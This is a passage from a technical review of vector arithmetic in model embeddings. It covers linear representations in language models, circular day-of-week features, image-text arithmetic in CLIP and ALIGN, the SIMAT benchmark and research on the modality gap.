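Park and colleagues also reported that most pairs of concepts were nearly perpendicular under their inner product, as the theory predicts. This is weak evidence for the theory, because almost any two directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular. The cosine between two random directions in n dimensions averages 0, with a standard deviation of about 1/√n. LLaMA-2's output vectors have 4,096 dimensions, so the standard deviation is about 0.016.

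*Intricacies of feature geometry* adds that the causal inner product makes the problem worse. Using it amounts to whitening the output vectors, which means stretching and squeezing the space until they spread equally in all directions. If a model had no more tokens than dimensions, whitening could make all the token vectors exactly perpendicular to each other, and any invented system of categories would then look well organised. Real models have more tokens than dimensions, so this holds only approximately. The critique tested for this effect on categories such as *mammal* and *animal*, using the whitening method from a later paper by Park and others. Categories filled with random objects gave the same perpendicular pattern, and so did random, untrained output vectors. *Joy* came out perpendicular to *sadness*, although one would expect opposites to point in opposite directions.

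The objection removes most of the support for the claim that this inner product reflects the structure of meaning. Some support remains because the concepts that were not perpendicular tended to be related, such as different verb forms or different pairs of languages. The evidence that offsets for the same concept share a direction still holds, because offsets in high dimensions are perpendicular by default, so parallel ones are unlikely to arise by chance. The steering results don't depend on perpendicularity alone either, since a random direction would not turn *king* into *queen*.

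Near-perpendicular directions are also useful to a model. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that the number of features a layer could hold as directions grows exponentially with its number of neurons.

### Addition inside the model

Park and colleagues added vectors from outside, whereas Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, looked for additions that a model makes by itself. They asked GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers, for the capital of Poland, and after each layer they converted the activation into a prediction as if that layer were the last. The top word was *Poland* up to layer 18 and *Warsaw* from layer 19 on. Layer 19's feedforward network, a component that takes in the activation and adds a vector to it, caused the change.

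They tested whether that vector meant "capital of" on an unrelated text, which repeated a few random words and a country, such as "table mug free China", so that the model would predict *China* next. When they replaced the outputs of the feedforward networks in layers 18 to 23 with the vector, the prediction became *Beijing*. They ran the same test for capitalising a word and for the past tense.

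Across all examples, the right answer became the model's top word for 21.3% of capitals, 53.5% of capitalisations and 7.8% of past tenses. These figures are low compared with analogy scores, but the test is harder because the model can still answer *China*, which the repeated text favours, whereas 3CosAdd excludes the question words. On average, the right capital rose from about 10th place to about 3rd. The intervention had no real effect for about 37% of capitals, and some errors were odd, such as Vienna for Armenia.

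Merullo and colleagues found the mechanism only in one-to-one relations, the type that static vectors also handle best. The mechanism seems to be used for recalling information from memory rather than copying it from the prompt. When they removed 24 feedforward layers from the 176-billion-parameter model BLOOM, accuracy fell by 73% on a task that required capitalising a colour word from the prompt, and by 17% when the model could copy the word unchanged. In GPT-J, the vectors worked well for capitalisation but less well for capital cities and the past tense. The paper shows that a model can answer by adding a reusable vector, but not that models usually do.

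### Frequent and rare facts

Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, asked why only some facts have a linear form. Their definition of linear is looser than a constant offset. They predict the object of a fact as Ws + b, where s is the activation for the subject, such as *France*, W is a matrix and b is a vector. They estimated W and b from how the model responds to small changes in s, averaged over eight examples. This makes a meaningless fit less likely than choosing a matrix freely to match a list of pairs. They then used W to edit s and measured how often the model switched to the object of another example, say from *Paris* to *Rome*. They call this rate causality.

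They compared average causality with how often the subject and object occur together in the training text, which for the OLMo models is open and contains about 2 trillion tokens. The correlation across relations was 0.82, higher than with the frequency of the subject alone (0.66) or the object alone (0.59). Average causality exceeded 0.9 once a relation's subject-object pairs had occurred together an average of about 1,000 times in OLMo-7B, 2,000 times in GPT-J and 4,000 times in the smaller OLMo-1B. They could also test earlier versions of the OLMo models, and found that the stage of training didn't matter.

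Countries and their largest cities did best. Companies and their chief executives did poorly, as did stars and their constellations, whose names occur together only about 21 times on average. OLMo-7B named the right constellation 84% of the time with five examples in the prompt, but causality was only 44%, so the model encodes these facts in some form that the matrix doesn't capture.

The correlation doesn't prove that co-occurrence creates the linear form. Merullo and colleagues don't claim that it does, since testing this properly would require retraining the models on altered text. Word2vec's analogies mostly still work when the sentences containing both words of a pair are removed from the training text, so a pair's frequency may partly be a proxy for how well the rest of the text describes each word.

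### Days of the week

Days of the week are the clearest hard case for vector offsets, because they are arranged regularly but no constant offset leads from each day to the next. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) found that in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B the activations for the seven days lie in order around a circle, as do those for the months. Co-occurrence statistics also predict such circles for static word vectors.

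If the days are evenly spaced around the circle, each step from one day to the next is turned 360/7 ≈ 51 degrees from the step before. The seven steps lead back to the start, so they add up to zero. Their offset concentration is −1/6, which is lower than for unrelated offsets even though the relation is regular. A matrix that rotates the plane by 51 degrees takes every day to the next one, so "the day after" is linear in the sense of the 2025 study of facts but not in the sense of king − man + woman.

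Engels and colleagues asked the models questions such as what day is two days from Monday. Llama 3 8B got 29 of 49 right and Mistral 7B got 31. The researchers then moved the day's position on the circle to that of another day and set the rest of the activation to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation did, which is good evidence that these models use the circle. GPT-2 also has the circle but got only 8 of 49 right, so its circle did not help with the task. *Arithmetic in the Wild*, a 2026 paper on Llama, disputes part of this, concluding that the model solves such problems by ordinary base-10 addition.

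Researchers also disagree about whether the space between the days means anything. Engels and colleagues saw phrases like "very early on Monday" shift the activation towards Sunday, and suggested that the circle represents continuous time. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, found the same shifts in Llama 3.1 8B, but the shifts for clock times were at most 6.3 degrees, and phrases like "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size. Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. Adding an equally long vector in the direction from "early" to "late", outside the plane of the circle, changed the prediction by about an hour. The days thus behave like seven separate states, and time of day behaves like an ordinary direction.

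Gupta and colleagues also took tens of thousands of web-page excerpts that end in a weekday and replaced that day with each of the other six. The text before the weekday shifted all seven activations together within the plane and mostly preserved their arrangement. The offset from *Monday* to *Tuesday* is therefore roughly parallel across contexts, though it differs from the offset from *Tuesday* to *Wednesday*.

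## Adding and subtracting image and text vectors

In a joint embedding space such as CLIP's, a sum can combine image and text vectors, whereas king − man + woman uses only word vectors. Researchers have tried three main operations, each based on a different assumption about the space.

| Operation | Example | What has to hold |
|---|---|---|
| Image + text | panda photo + "Australia" | Pictures that fit both the photo and the text lie near the sum |
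| Image − text + text | blue car photo − "blue" + "red" | The offset between the texts is close to the offset between matching images |
| Image − image | photo of many basketballs − photo of one | The difference contains only the concept that changed, and some phrase lies in its direction |

Adding a text vector to an image vector assumes the least of these operations, because it doesn't need constant offsets. If I is the photo's vector and T is the text's vector, both of length 1, then the stored image x nearest to I + T is the one with the highest value of x·I + x·T. The search therefore looks for pictures similar to both the photo and the text.

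Image − text + text is 3CosAdd with a photograph in place of *king* and two texts in place of *man* and *woman*. An image x gets the score

x·I + x·(new text) − x·(old text)

Adding a text offset to an image vector works as intended only if the space has offset alignment, meaning that the text offset and the image offset for the same change point in the same direction. But as with word analogies, similarity to the starting image counts towards the score even if the offset is useless.

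In both operations, x·I compares one image with another, whereas contrastive training compares images only with texts. Jia and colleagues found that their model ALIGN beat earlier models by less in image-to-image search than in text-to-image search, and they suspect this is because training did not compare images with each other.

### From day to night

Kiros, Salakhutdinov and Zemel (2014), in *Unifying Visual-Semantic Embeddings with Multimodal Neural Language Models*, asked whether the regularities of word vectors carry over to a space that also holds images. They trained a model to place photographs near their captions, where a caption's vector was the sum of its word vectors. For such a model, the arithmetic follows from the training goal:

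1. The photo of a blue car lies near its caption, so *blue* + *car* ≈ I(blue car).
2. In the same way, *red* + *car* ≈ I(red car).
3. Subtracting one from the other gives I(red car) ≈ I(blue car) − *blue* + *red*.

Caption vectors are additive by design, so training only has to position the photographs' vectors correctly. The arithmetic is still approximate because the model also rescales each caption vector to length 1.

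In one of their examples, they took a photo of a building, subtracted *day* and added *night*, and got night images. Searching for *night* alone returned arbitrary pictures taken at night, so the photo contributed to the result. They named three conditions for sensible results: the model must recognise what is in the image, the subtracted word must be relevant to it, and the searched images must include a suitable one.

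The evidence consists of selected examples. Kiros and colleagues showed the four nearest images for each query, taken from the model's own training set, and didn't report how often the method worked. They could remove the poor results that sometimes appeared among good ones by fetching more images and sorting them by distance to the group's average. Failures are also hard to interpret, since a bad result can come from a misread photograph, an irrelevant word or the lack of a matching picture rather than a bad offset.

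The arithmetic worked much worse when an LSTM, a network that reads the words in order, encoded the captions. But the LSTM was much better at ordinary image search. The newer text encoders in CLIP and ALIGN don't add up word vectors either, so their design doesn't guarantee that the arithmetic will work.

### Scores for word swaps

Vo, Jiang and Hays (2019), in *Let's Transfer Transformations of Shared Semantic Representations*, measured how often this arithmetic retrieves the right image. To build the SIC112 benchmark, they wrote 112 simple captions, each with a subject, a verb and a background, and collected about 15 photos for each from Google image search. Each query is a photo and a word swap, such as *beach* to *street*, and the retrieved photo is correct if it belongs to the caption with the swapped word. A random guess would be right about 1% of the time.

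Their own method learns the change from text. A small network takes the vector of a caption and a pair of words, and learns to produce the vector of the caption with one word replaced by the other. Because photos and captions share a space, Vo and colleagues could then apply the network to photos without having any examples of changed photos. They compared it with plain arithmetic and with a detour through text, which finds a caption for the photo, swaps the word and searches with the new caption. The upper bound is a search with the correct target caption. The percentages of correct answers were:

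| Method | Subject changed | Verb changed | Background changed | Background changed, unfamiliar subject | All queries, correct image in top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photo alone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 12.9 |
| Arithmetic | 19.2 | 12.5 | 23.4 | 43.5 | 59.5 |
| Detour through text | 19.7 | 14.9 | 17.0 | 12.5 | 45.7 |
| Learned change | 27.4 | 23.5 | 26.0 | 38.2 | 64.0 |
| Correct target caption | 40.6 | 40.3 | 39.8 | 29.6 | 82.4 |

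Arithmetic was right 20.5% of the time overall, far above chance and about half the rate for the correct caption. It did worst on verbs, where the learned network did almost twice as well. Vo and colleagues suspect that the model relies on nouns to match photos with captions and so learns little about verbs.

Arithmetic did best on subjects that the training captions never mentioned, such as stormtroopers, where it beat even the correct caption. The photo's vector evidently holds information about the stormtrooper that the text encoder can't supply, and the arithmetic keeps it. This is the best case for editing a photo's vector instead of describing the photo in words.

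A correct answer in SIC112 has the right caption, but it may otherwise look nothing like the original photo. In *Joint Visual-Textual Embedding for Multimodal Style Search*, Sadeh, Fritz and colleagues (2019) scored similarity to the original and match to the request separately. They worked at Amazon on fashion search, where a shopper might want the same dress in another colour. Their model also adds up word vectors, and a query subtracts the vectors of the unwanted words from the product photo's vector and adds those of the wanted words. They tested it with 1,500 queries on 1.5 million garments, using a separate image model to score visual similarity and the product descriptions to score the match to the request. Both scores run from 0 to 1 and give more weight to results near the top of the list.

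For colour changes, arithmetic scored 0.80 on looks but only 0.41 on the request. When Sadeh and colleagues multiplied each garment's score by the estimated probability that it had the requested properties, the score for the request rose to 0.59 and the score for looks fell to 0.62. A method can improve on one goal by doing worse on the other, and a single success rate would not show this.

### Image plus text in ALIGN

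Jia and colleagues tested this arithmetic with ALIGN by searching 160 million images that were not in its training data. They added text embeddings to photo embeddings to find, for example, the Australian equivalent of a panda or a beige version of a pair of black shoes. They also subtracted text embeddings to find similar scenes without a particular object.

They normalised both vectors before adding them, and found that a weight of 2 for the text and 1 for the image gave the best results. If a photo and a text have a cosine of 0.2, their equally weighted sum has a cosine of 0.77 with each. Doubling the weight on the text raises the sum's cosine with the text to 0.91 and lowers its cosine with the photo to 0.58, so the results will follow the text more closely.

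Jia and colleagues chose the weight of 2 by looking at retrieved pictures, not by computing a score, and they add that equal weights also work well. They present the examples as evidence that linear relationships between image and text vectors emerge in training, as they do in word2vec. The additions are weak evidence for this, since a picture of an Australian animal can come first just because it is similar to both the panda photo and the word "Australia". The subtractions are more relevant, but there are only a few, and all were selected as examples.

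### Differences between images, in words

In *ZeroCap*, Tewel, Shalev and colleagues (2021) subtracted one photo's vector from another's and generated text from the result. Their system writes with GPT-2, steered by CLIP. At each step, CLIP compares the vectors of possible continuations with a target vector, and the system adjusts GPT-2 to favour those with a high cosine similarity. Using a single photo's vector as the target produces a caption, and using the difference between two photos' vectors should produce a description of what changed.

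Subtracting the vector for a photo of an aeroplane from the vector for a drawing of one gave "A caricature illustration". In the same way, a red apple minus a green one gave "Red", and many basketballs minus one gave "a bunch". But a skateboard tournament minus a skateboard gave "The event", while subtracting in the opposite order gave "schematic fossil view".

The failure occurs because the cosine of any phrase with −d, the reverse of a difference d, is minus its cosine with d. The best phrase for the reverse is therefore the one least similar to d. This works for the apples because one colour replaces another and "green" lies opposite "red". No phrase means "not an event" in the same way, so the system returns whichever phrase lies farthest from "The event".

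ZeroCap also completes analogies. Given a photo of Obama, minus the American flag, plus the German flag, it produced "Angela Merkel". Tewel and colleagues tested this on 320 relations of five types, such as foods and their countries. For example, they subtracted a picture of sushi from one for Japan, added the result to a photo of pizza and checked whether "Italy" was among the first five words of the output. Success rates for all five types were between 28% and 33%. Some wrong answers were close, such as Sydney instead of Canberra.

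The rate is hard to interpret because it was compared with the rate of another captioning system that used the same arithmetic. That system scored between 0% and 5% on four of the types and 24% on leaders and their countries. The comparison doesn't show how often ZeroCap would produce "Italy" from the pizza photo alone. Tests of word analogies have the same problem.

One can also see what a vector contains by turning it back into a picture, as Zbinden (2022) did in *Implementing and Experimenting with Diffusion Models for Text-to-Image Generation* with an image generator that takes CLIP image vectors as input. Averaging the vectors of a mountain photo and a beach photo gave a picture with both. Subtracting one image vector from another should have left a palm tree but gave an odd picture instead. Zbinden suggests that the difference lies in a part of the space not covered by the generator's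 training images. This is plausible, since subtraction cancels whatever all image vectors have in common. It also fits with ZeroCap's partial success, because ZeroCap only compares the difference with texts and never treats it as the vector of an image.

Zbinden also generated pictures from the text vectors for man + queen − woman. They were indistinguishable from pictures generated from "An image of a king", but most of the king pictures showed a man in a suit and could equally well have come from "An image of a man".

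### SIMAT

Couairon, Douze and colleagues (2021), in *Embedding Arithmetic of Multimodal Queries for Image Retrieval*, built a larger benchmark called SIMAT, short for Semantic Image Transformation. It has 5,989 images and 17,996 queries, each of which asks for one element of an image to change. The images come from Visual Genome, a collection in which people have labelled the objects in photos and the relations between them. Couairon and colleagues made the benchmark as follows:

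1. They took labels of the form subject, relation, object, such as *man, sitting on, chair*, and cropped each photo to the part that contains the subject and object. The subject is always a person or an animal.
2. They kept 645 different combinations and wrote a caption for each by hand.
3. They allowed a change only if the result is also among the 645. *Chair* can become *bench* only if some image shows a man sitting on a bench.
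4. They dropped a query unless the original photo clearly fitted its own caption and clearly didn't fit the target caption, according to OSCAR, a separate model that estimates the probability that a caption describes an image. The limits were above 0.9 and below 0.1.

These rules ensure that the subtracted word is relevant to the photo and that the collection contains a suitable image, two of the conditions Kiros and colleagues named. A failure is therefore more informative than in the earlier examples. The changes are still simple word swaps, whereas newer benchmarks use free-form instructions.

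For each query, the method computes

x = I + λ · (T(new word) − T(old word))

and returns the image with the highest cosine with x. The number λ sets the strength of the change. The method can't return the original photo, much as 3CosAdd can't return a question word. Since the original is never a right answer in SIMAT, this rule can only help.

A result counts as a success if OSCAR gives the target caption a probability above 0.5 for the retrieved image. The SIMAT score is the percentage of successes, with less weight on the most frequent changes. Couairon and colleagues chose OSCAR over the labels because many images fit more than one label, so comparing labels would reject good results. The score depends only on whether the retrieved image has the right subject, relation and object, and not on how closely its colours, lighting and background match the original's.

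### How λ trades the image against the change

An invented example with three-number vectors shows what λ does. The first number is positive for dogs and negative for cats, the second is high for grass, and the third stands for everything else. The original photo, a cat on grass, is (−4, 7, 4). The other images in the collection are another cat on grass at (−4, 8, 1), a dog on grass at (4, 7, 4) and a dog on a sofa at (8, 1, 4). All four vectors have length 9. The text offset *dog* − *cat* is (3, 0, 0). It has the right direction but is too short, because the difference between the original photo and the dog on grass is (8, 0, 0).

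| λ | Edited vector | Cosine with other cat on grass | Cosine with dog on grass | Cosine with dog on sofa | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (−4, 7, 4) | 0.94 | 0.60 | −0.11 | other cat on grass |
| 1 | (−1, 7, 4) | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.21 | other cat on grass |
| 2 | (2, 7, 4) | 0.70 | 0.98 | 0.52 | dog on grass |
| 3 | (5, 7, 4) | 0.47 | 1.00 | 0.74 | dog on grass |
| 6 | (14, 7, 4) | 0.03 | 0.83 | 0.93 | dog on sofa |

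At λ = 1, the change is too small and the search returns another cat. At λ = 6, the change outweighs the photo, so the search returns the most dog-like image, which has no grass. Any λ between about 1.1 and 4.8 gives the right answer in this example. Real text offsets also point partly in the wrong direction, and a larger λ increases that error.

### What SIMAT found

Couairon and colleagues first tested CLIP without further training. The table shows the percentage of successes for the nearest image and for the best of the five nearest.

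| Method | Nearest image | Best of five |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, λ = 1 | 15.9 | 39.2 |
| Arithmetic, λ = 3 | 35.4 | 67.6 |
| Photo replaced by nearest caption, then arithmetic | 39.7 | 71.0 |
| Target caption alone | 65.9 | 95.6 |

Tripling the text offset more than doubled the score, so CLIP's text offsets are too short for the images, as in the invented example. But arithmetic on the photo's vector still did worse than replacing the photo with the nearest of SIMAT's captions and editing that caption's vector.

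On SIC112, the detour through text had done worse than arithmetic. One reason for the difference may be that the SIMAT detour chose from 645 captions that always included the right one, whereas the SIC112 detour searched 400,000 general captions.

Searching with only the target caption gets the highest score on SIMAT, even though it doesn't use the photo. SIMAT therefore can't measure the main advantage of starting from a photo, which is keeping details that no caption mentions. Sadeh and colleagues' separate score for appearance would measure it.

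Couairon and colleagues then added one trainable layer after each of CLIP's two frozen encoders and trained the layers on COCO's captioned photos. They kept the temperature τ of the contrastive loss fixed during training and compared runs with different values. The best combination on the half of the queries set aside for tuning was τ = 0.1 and λ = 1, and the SIMAT score rose to 48.2%. As τ increased from 0.01 to 1, the best λ fell.

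One likely reason is that a given difference in cosine has less effect at a higher temperature, so training has to push the cosines of right and wrong captions further apart. Swapping a word in a caption then changes an image's score more, and the offset needs less amplification.

Couairon and colleagues see the result as a sign of better geometry, because simple vector addition predicts λ = 1. A change of scale doesn't explain the whole gain, since the original CLIP reached only 35.4% with λ = 3. But the extra training also raised the score for the target caption alone from 65.9% to 75.4%, so much of the 12.8-point improvement over the original CLIP's 35.4% could come from better matching of images and captions in general.

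However, a model that matches images and text better isn't always better at arithmetic. Search on COCO was best at τ = 0.01, while arithmetic was best at 0.1. When Couairon and colleagues replaced CLIP's image encoder with the weaker ResNet-50, the share of COCO searches that ranked the right image first fell from 34.8% to 22.3%, but the SIMAT score fell only from 48.2% to 44.5%.

They also tried other text encoders, all with CLIP's image encoder and τ = 0.1. FastText adds up word vectors, while LaBSE and LASER encode whole sentences in many languages. "Edited captions" gives the success rate when the same offset is added to the caption's vector instead of the photo's. The last column uses offsets averaged over pairs of full captions.

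| Text encoder | Right image first on COCO (%) | Edited captions (%) | SIMAT, word offsets, λ = 1 (%) | SIMAT, caption offsets, λ = 1.2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 34.8 | 82.4 | 48.2 | 51.5 |
| FastText | 21.9 | 94.4 | 47.5 | 46.5 |
| LaBSE | 24.9 | 92.9 | 41.9 | 46.5 |
| LASER | 22.8 | 92.8 | 37.7 | 45.0 |

FastText's offsets work for 94.4% of captions but only 47.5% of photos, so the regularity of the text vectors does not limit the arithmetic. The loss occurs when an offset from text is applied to an image, though part of it is ordinary search error, since FastText reaches only 70.6% even with the target caption.

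LaBSE and LASER did better with caption offsets, which suggests that single words are a poor input for encoders trained on sentences. With CLIP, caption offsets reached 53.5% at λ = 1.5. These scores are useful for diagnosis but are not a fair result, because the offsets come from the benchmark's own captions.

The best model's failures are often partial. For a man leaning on a rail, it returned an image with a bench. In one frequent type of error, the new object is present but the relation has changed. Couairon and colleagues suspect that in these cases the search kept something else from the photo, such as a dog.

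Other researchers have since raised SIMAT scores further by retraining. Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings*, changed the arithmetic instead of the models. They studied six models, including CLIP and SigLIP 2, with sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite a vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Some directions were active for both images and texts, and others for only one. Using only the shared directions in the arithmetic kept the edited vectors closer to real image vectors and improved retrieval.

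## The modality gap and misaligned image and text offsets

The operation image − text + text adds the difference between two text vectors to an image vector. This can go wrong in two ways. Text vectors lie in a different region from image vectors, so the result may fall where neither kind occurs. The difference between two text vectors may also point in a different direction from the difference between the matching image vectors. Shifting every text vector by the same vector would move them without changing the differences between them, so fixing one problem need not fix the other.

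### Why images and texts lie apart

Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) first described the separation in *Mind the Gap* and named it the modality gap. They measured it as the distance between the average image vector and the average text vector. In CLIP, this distance was 0.82 for 5,000 captioned photographs from COCO, out of a maximum of 2 for unit vectors. They found the same separation in models that pair text with videos, medical images or amino-acid sequences.

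The modality gap exists before any training. A deep neural network tends to map all its inputs into a narrow cone, so its output vectors point in similar directions. At the last layer of CLIP's encoders, the average cosine was 0.47 between two images and 0.51 between two texts, whereas unrelated directions in hundreds of dimensions have a cosine near 0. In an image network with random weights, the average was 0.99, and a cone appeared even when the input was random noise. Liang and colleagues initialized one network 25 times with different random weights and got a different cone each time from the same data. CLIP's two encoders also start from different random weights, so their outputs would begin in different places even if both received the same images.

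CLIP's training doesn't bring the two cones together, although training could in principle. Liang and colleagues investigated why by sliding CLIP's image and text vectors towards each other and recomputing the contrastive loss. At a temperature of 0.01, the value CLIP reaches by the end of training, the loss was lowest at the original distance and rose as the gap closed. At higher temperatures, closing the gap lowered the loss.

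They also trained two small versions of CLIP on COCO to compare the effects of the starting point and the loss. The gap in the ordinary version grew from 1.19 to 1.30. For the other, they rotated the text vectors onto the image vectors before training, which cut the initial gap to 0.04, but it still grew to 0.75. So the loss can open a gap by itself, and starting with the image and text vectors apart makes the final gap larger.

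### How the loss opens a gap

Fahim, Murphy and Fyshe (2024), in *It's Not a Modality Gap*, went further and used only images. They trained two image encoders on 2,048 photographs, pairing each photograph with itself. The two encoders' vectors overlapped at the start, and a linear classifier could only guess which encoder a vector came from. After training had brought the loss to zero, the classifier could tell with 100% accuracy. They concluded that the loss causes the gap and proposed the name "contrastive gap".

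However, the distance between the two averages had grown only from 0.00 to 0.06. Two sets of points can be perfectly separable even when they are very close together, so this experiment shows that the loss separates the two encoders' embeddings, but not that it pushes them as far apart as CLIP's.

Mager, Nassar and Hansen (2026), in *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning*, found that the size of the gap depends on the training temperature. They gave two encoders identical starting weights and trained them on differently distorted copies of handwritten digits, at 14 temperatures. At a temperature of 0.01, the encoders' average embeddings ended 0.75 apart. This distance shrank steadily as the temperature rose, then stayed near 0.07 at temperatures of about 0.09 and above, where a classifier could no longer tell the encoders apart.

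Their explanation depends on the mistakes that a model can't avoid. At a low temperature τ, an image whose right caption ranks first adds almost nothing to the loss. An image whose best wrong caption ranks first adds about

(cosine with the wrong caption − cosine with the right caption) / τ

which is very large when τ is small. The model can reduce this cost without correcting the mistake, by squeezing all its cosines together. Suppose that each image has one right and one wrong caption, and that the model ranks them correctly for nine images in ten. The average losses are then:

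| Temperature | Winning caption leads by 0.10 | Winning caption leads by 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.41 |
| 1 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

At a temperature of 0.01, squeezing the cosine similarities into a narrower range more than halves the loss, even though the model still gets the same image wrong. At a temperature of 1, squeezing them raises the loss.

If an image has nearly the same cosine with every caption, and that cosine is well below 1, the captions form a tight cluster some distance from the image, which is the modality gap. The last step of the argument is less rigorous than the rest, because the cosines would also be nearly equal if all the embeddings collapsed onto one point. Mager and colleagues reply that training pushes the cosine towards 1 for right captions and towards 0 for wrong ones, so the average falls in between.

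This explanation fits the earlier results. In a simulation with six image-caption pairs, Liang and colleagues found that closing the gap at low temperature raised the loss only when two of the pairs were mismatched. Fahim and colleagues trained until no mistakes were left, and the image and text averages hardly moved apart.

Papers from 2026 still disagree about what causes the gap. *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?* (2026) proves that the gap arises from the starting weights together with the dynamics of the loss. *The Geometry of Compromise* (2026) attributes it to the part of the loss that pushes wrong pairs apart, rather than to the starting weights, and *Closing the Modality Gap Aligns Group-Wise Semantics* (2026) also identifies training as the root cause. Part of the disagreement is over whether "cause" means what is sufficient to produce a gap or what determines its size. The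 experiments consistently show that the contrastive loss at a low temperature is sufficient, and the comparison by Liang and colleagues is good evidence that the starting weights affect the size.

### What the gap does to a sum

Let m(I) be the average of all image vectors and m(T) the average of all text vectors. Any image vector is then m(I) + c, where c is what distinguishes this image from the others, and any text vector is m(T) + d. The operations on image and text vectors treat the averages differently:

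- Image + text gives m(I) + m(T) + c + d, which contains both averages and so belongs to neither region.
- Image − text + text gives m(I) + c − d₁ + d₂. The text average cancels, and the result keeps the image average.
- Image − image gives c₁ − c₂, which contains no average at all.

A plain sum can still rank images well. In a made-up three-dimensional space, the first coordinate is 6 for every image and −6 for every text, so it records only the modality. The second is positive for dogs and negative for cats, and the third is positive for grass and negative for sofas. The texts "dog" and "cat" are (−6, 2, 0) and (−6, −2, 0). The starting photo shows a cat on grass, (6, −2, 3), and the goal is to find a photo of a dog on grass.

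1. The plain sum, with a weight of 2 on the text as in the ALIGN examples, is (6, −2, 3) + 2 · (−6, 2, 0) = (−6, 2, 3). This lies in the text region.
2. The version with a text offset is (6, −2, 3) + (−6, 2, 0) − (−6, −2, 0) = (6, 2, 3). This is exactly the vector of the dog on grass.

All four images have length 7, so their dot products with a query rank them in the same order as cosines would:

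| Image | Vector | Score with the plain sum | Score with the text offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog on grass | (6, 2, 3) | −23 | 49 |
| Cat on grass | (6, −2, 3) | −31 | 41 |
| Dog on sofa | (6, 2, −3) | −41 | 31 |
| Cat on sofa | (6, −2, −3) | −49 | 23 |

The plain sum has a negative cosine with every image, but the images rank in the same order as with the text offset. Each score is 72 lower because the first number contributes −36 instead of 36, and lowering every score by the same amount doesn't change the order.

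The argument fails if the images differ in how strongly they carry the modality part. For example, another photo of a cat on grass at (2, −3, 6) also has length 7. With the plain sum it scores 0 and ranks above the dog on grass, but with the text offset it scores 24 and ranks well below it. Dhimoïla and colleagues prove the general rule for spaces in which modality and content are perpendicular. Removing the modality part of a query reverses the order of two candidates only when that part gives the candidate with the weaker content match an advantage larger than the difference in their content scores.

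In search, then, the gap does harm only through the variation among images, and using a difference of two texts removes that harm too. An image generator is more sensitive, because neither the plain sum nor the difference of two images resembles the image vectors it was trained on.

### Fine-tuning that narrows the gap

Since the text average cancels in SIMAT's formula, which adds a difference of two word vectors to a photo's vector, closing the gap should do little for the SIMAT score. Fahim and colleagues nonetheless raised the score by fine-tuning CLIP to reduce the gap. CLIP's loss pushes an image away from wrong captions but never away from other images, so the images can stay in their narrow cone. They added two terms to it, which earlier work had proposed for models with a single modality. The uniformity term is

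log of the average of exp(−2 · |x − x′|²) over pairs of images x and x′

and a matching term for pairs of texts. It falls as the vectors spread out. The alignment term is the average squared distance between an image and its own caption. A third version of the loss also spreads images away from wrong captions in the same way. Fahim and colleagues fine-tuned each version on COCO and computed SIMAT scores with λ = 1, where λ is the strength of the text offset. The gap and search figures below are for vectors with 128 dimensions:

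| Loss | Gap | Accuracy of telling images from texts (%) | Right image first on COCO (%) | SIMAT score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP's own loss | 0.66 | 100 | 27 | 36.02 |
| With uniformity and alignment | 0.08 | 73 | 25 | 42.18 |
| With cross-modal uniformity as well | 0.14 | 83 | 27 | 42.47 |

The baseline of 36.02 is already a fine-tuned model, so the gain of about 6.5 points doesn't come from training on COCO alone. Fahim and colleagues take the gain as a sign that closing the gap makes the space more consistent, but the version with the larger remaining gap scores slightly higher. Spreading out the text vectors also lengthens the offsets between them, which Couairon and colleagues had found too short in the original CLIP. Fahim and colleagues report only λ = 1, so the longer offsets may be a simpler explanation for part of the gain. Comparing the models at the best λ for each would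 test this.

Couairon and colleagues' results are ambiguous in a similar way. They got their best results by training with a temperature of 0.1, and Liang and colleagues found that fine-tuning CLIP on COCO at that temperature considerably reduces the gap. But a higher temperature also changes the spread of the vectors, so the improvement can't be attributed to the smaller gap alone.

Mager and colleagues compared several ways of closing the gap when fine-tuning CLIP on COCO. One was to raise the temperature to 0.7 during training, and another was to add the terms of Fahim and colleagues. Their own method, xNCE, changes which wrong answers the model has to reject. It swaps a small share of the images and captions in each batch, so that an image must sometimes beat other images as well as captions. Pushing all the captions away from all the images then no longer pays, because the wrong images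 would rank above the right caption. The last two columns show the change, in percentage points, compared with CLIP's own loss:

| Fine-tuning | Gap | Right image first on COCO | Zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP's own loss | 0.88 | 0 | 0 |
| Temperature raised to 0.7 | 0.02 | −27.6 | −36.4 |
| Terms of Fahim and colleagues | 0.12 | −0.7 | −8.3 |
| xNCE with 1% swapped | 0.12 | 0.0 | +2.1 |

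Two models with the same gap of 0.12 differ by more than ten points on ImageNet, so the size of the gap is a poor guide to how good a model is. Fahim and colleagues reported that their terms improve zero-shot accuracy, but they reduced CLIP to between 32 and 128 dimensions. At 128 dimensions, their models got only 13% to 15% on ImageNet. Mager and colleagues didn't test vector arithmetic, so it is unknown whether xNCE also improves the SIMAT score.

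Shifting a trained model's vectors also has mixed effects. Liang and colleagues raised CLIP's accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small labelled images, from 90.1% to 90.8% by widening the gap. On CIFAR-100, which has ten times as many categories, they raised it from 66.6% to 67.4% by narrowing the gap. *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?* also reports inconsistent effects on accuracy, but concludes that the gap makes models less robust to changes such as reworded captions. *When Modality Gap Reduction Fails* (2026) examines a possible side effect, a change in how a classifier's predictions are distributed across categories.

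### Shared and single-modality features

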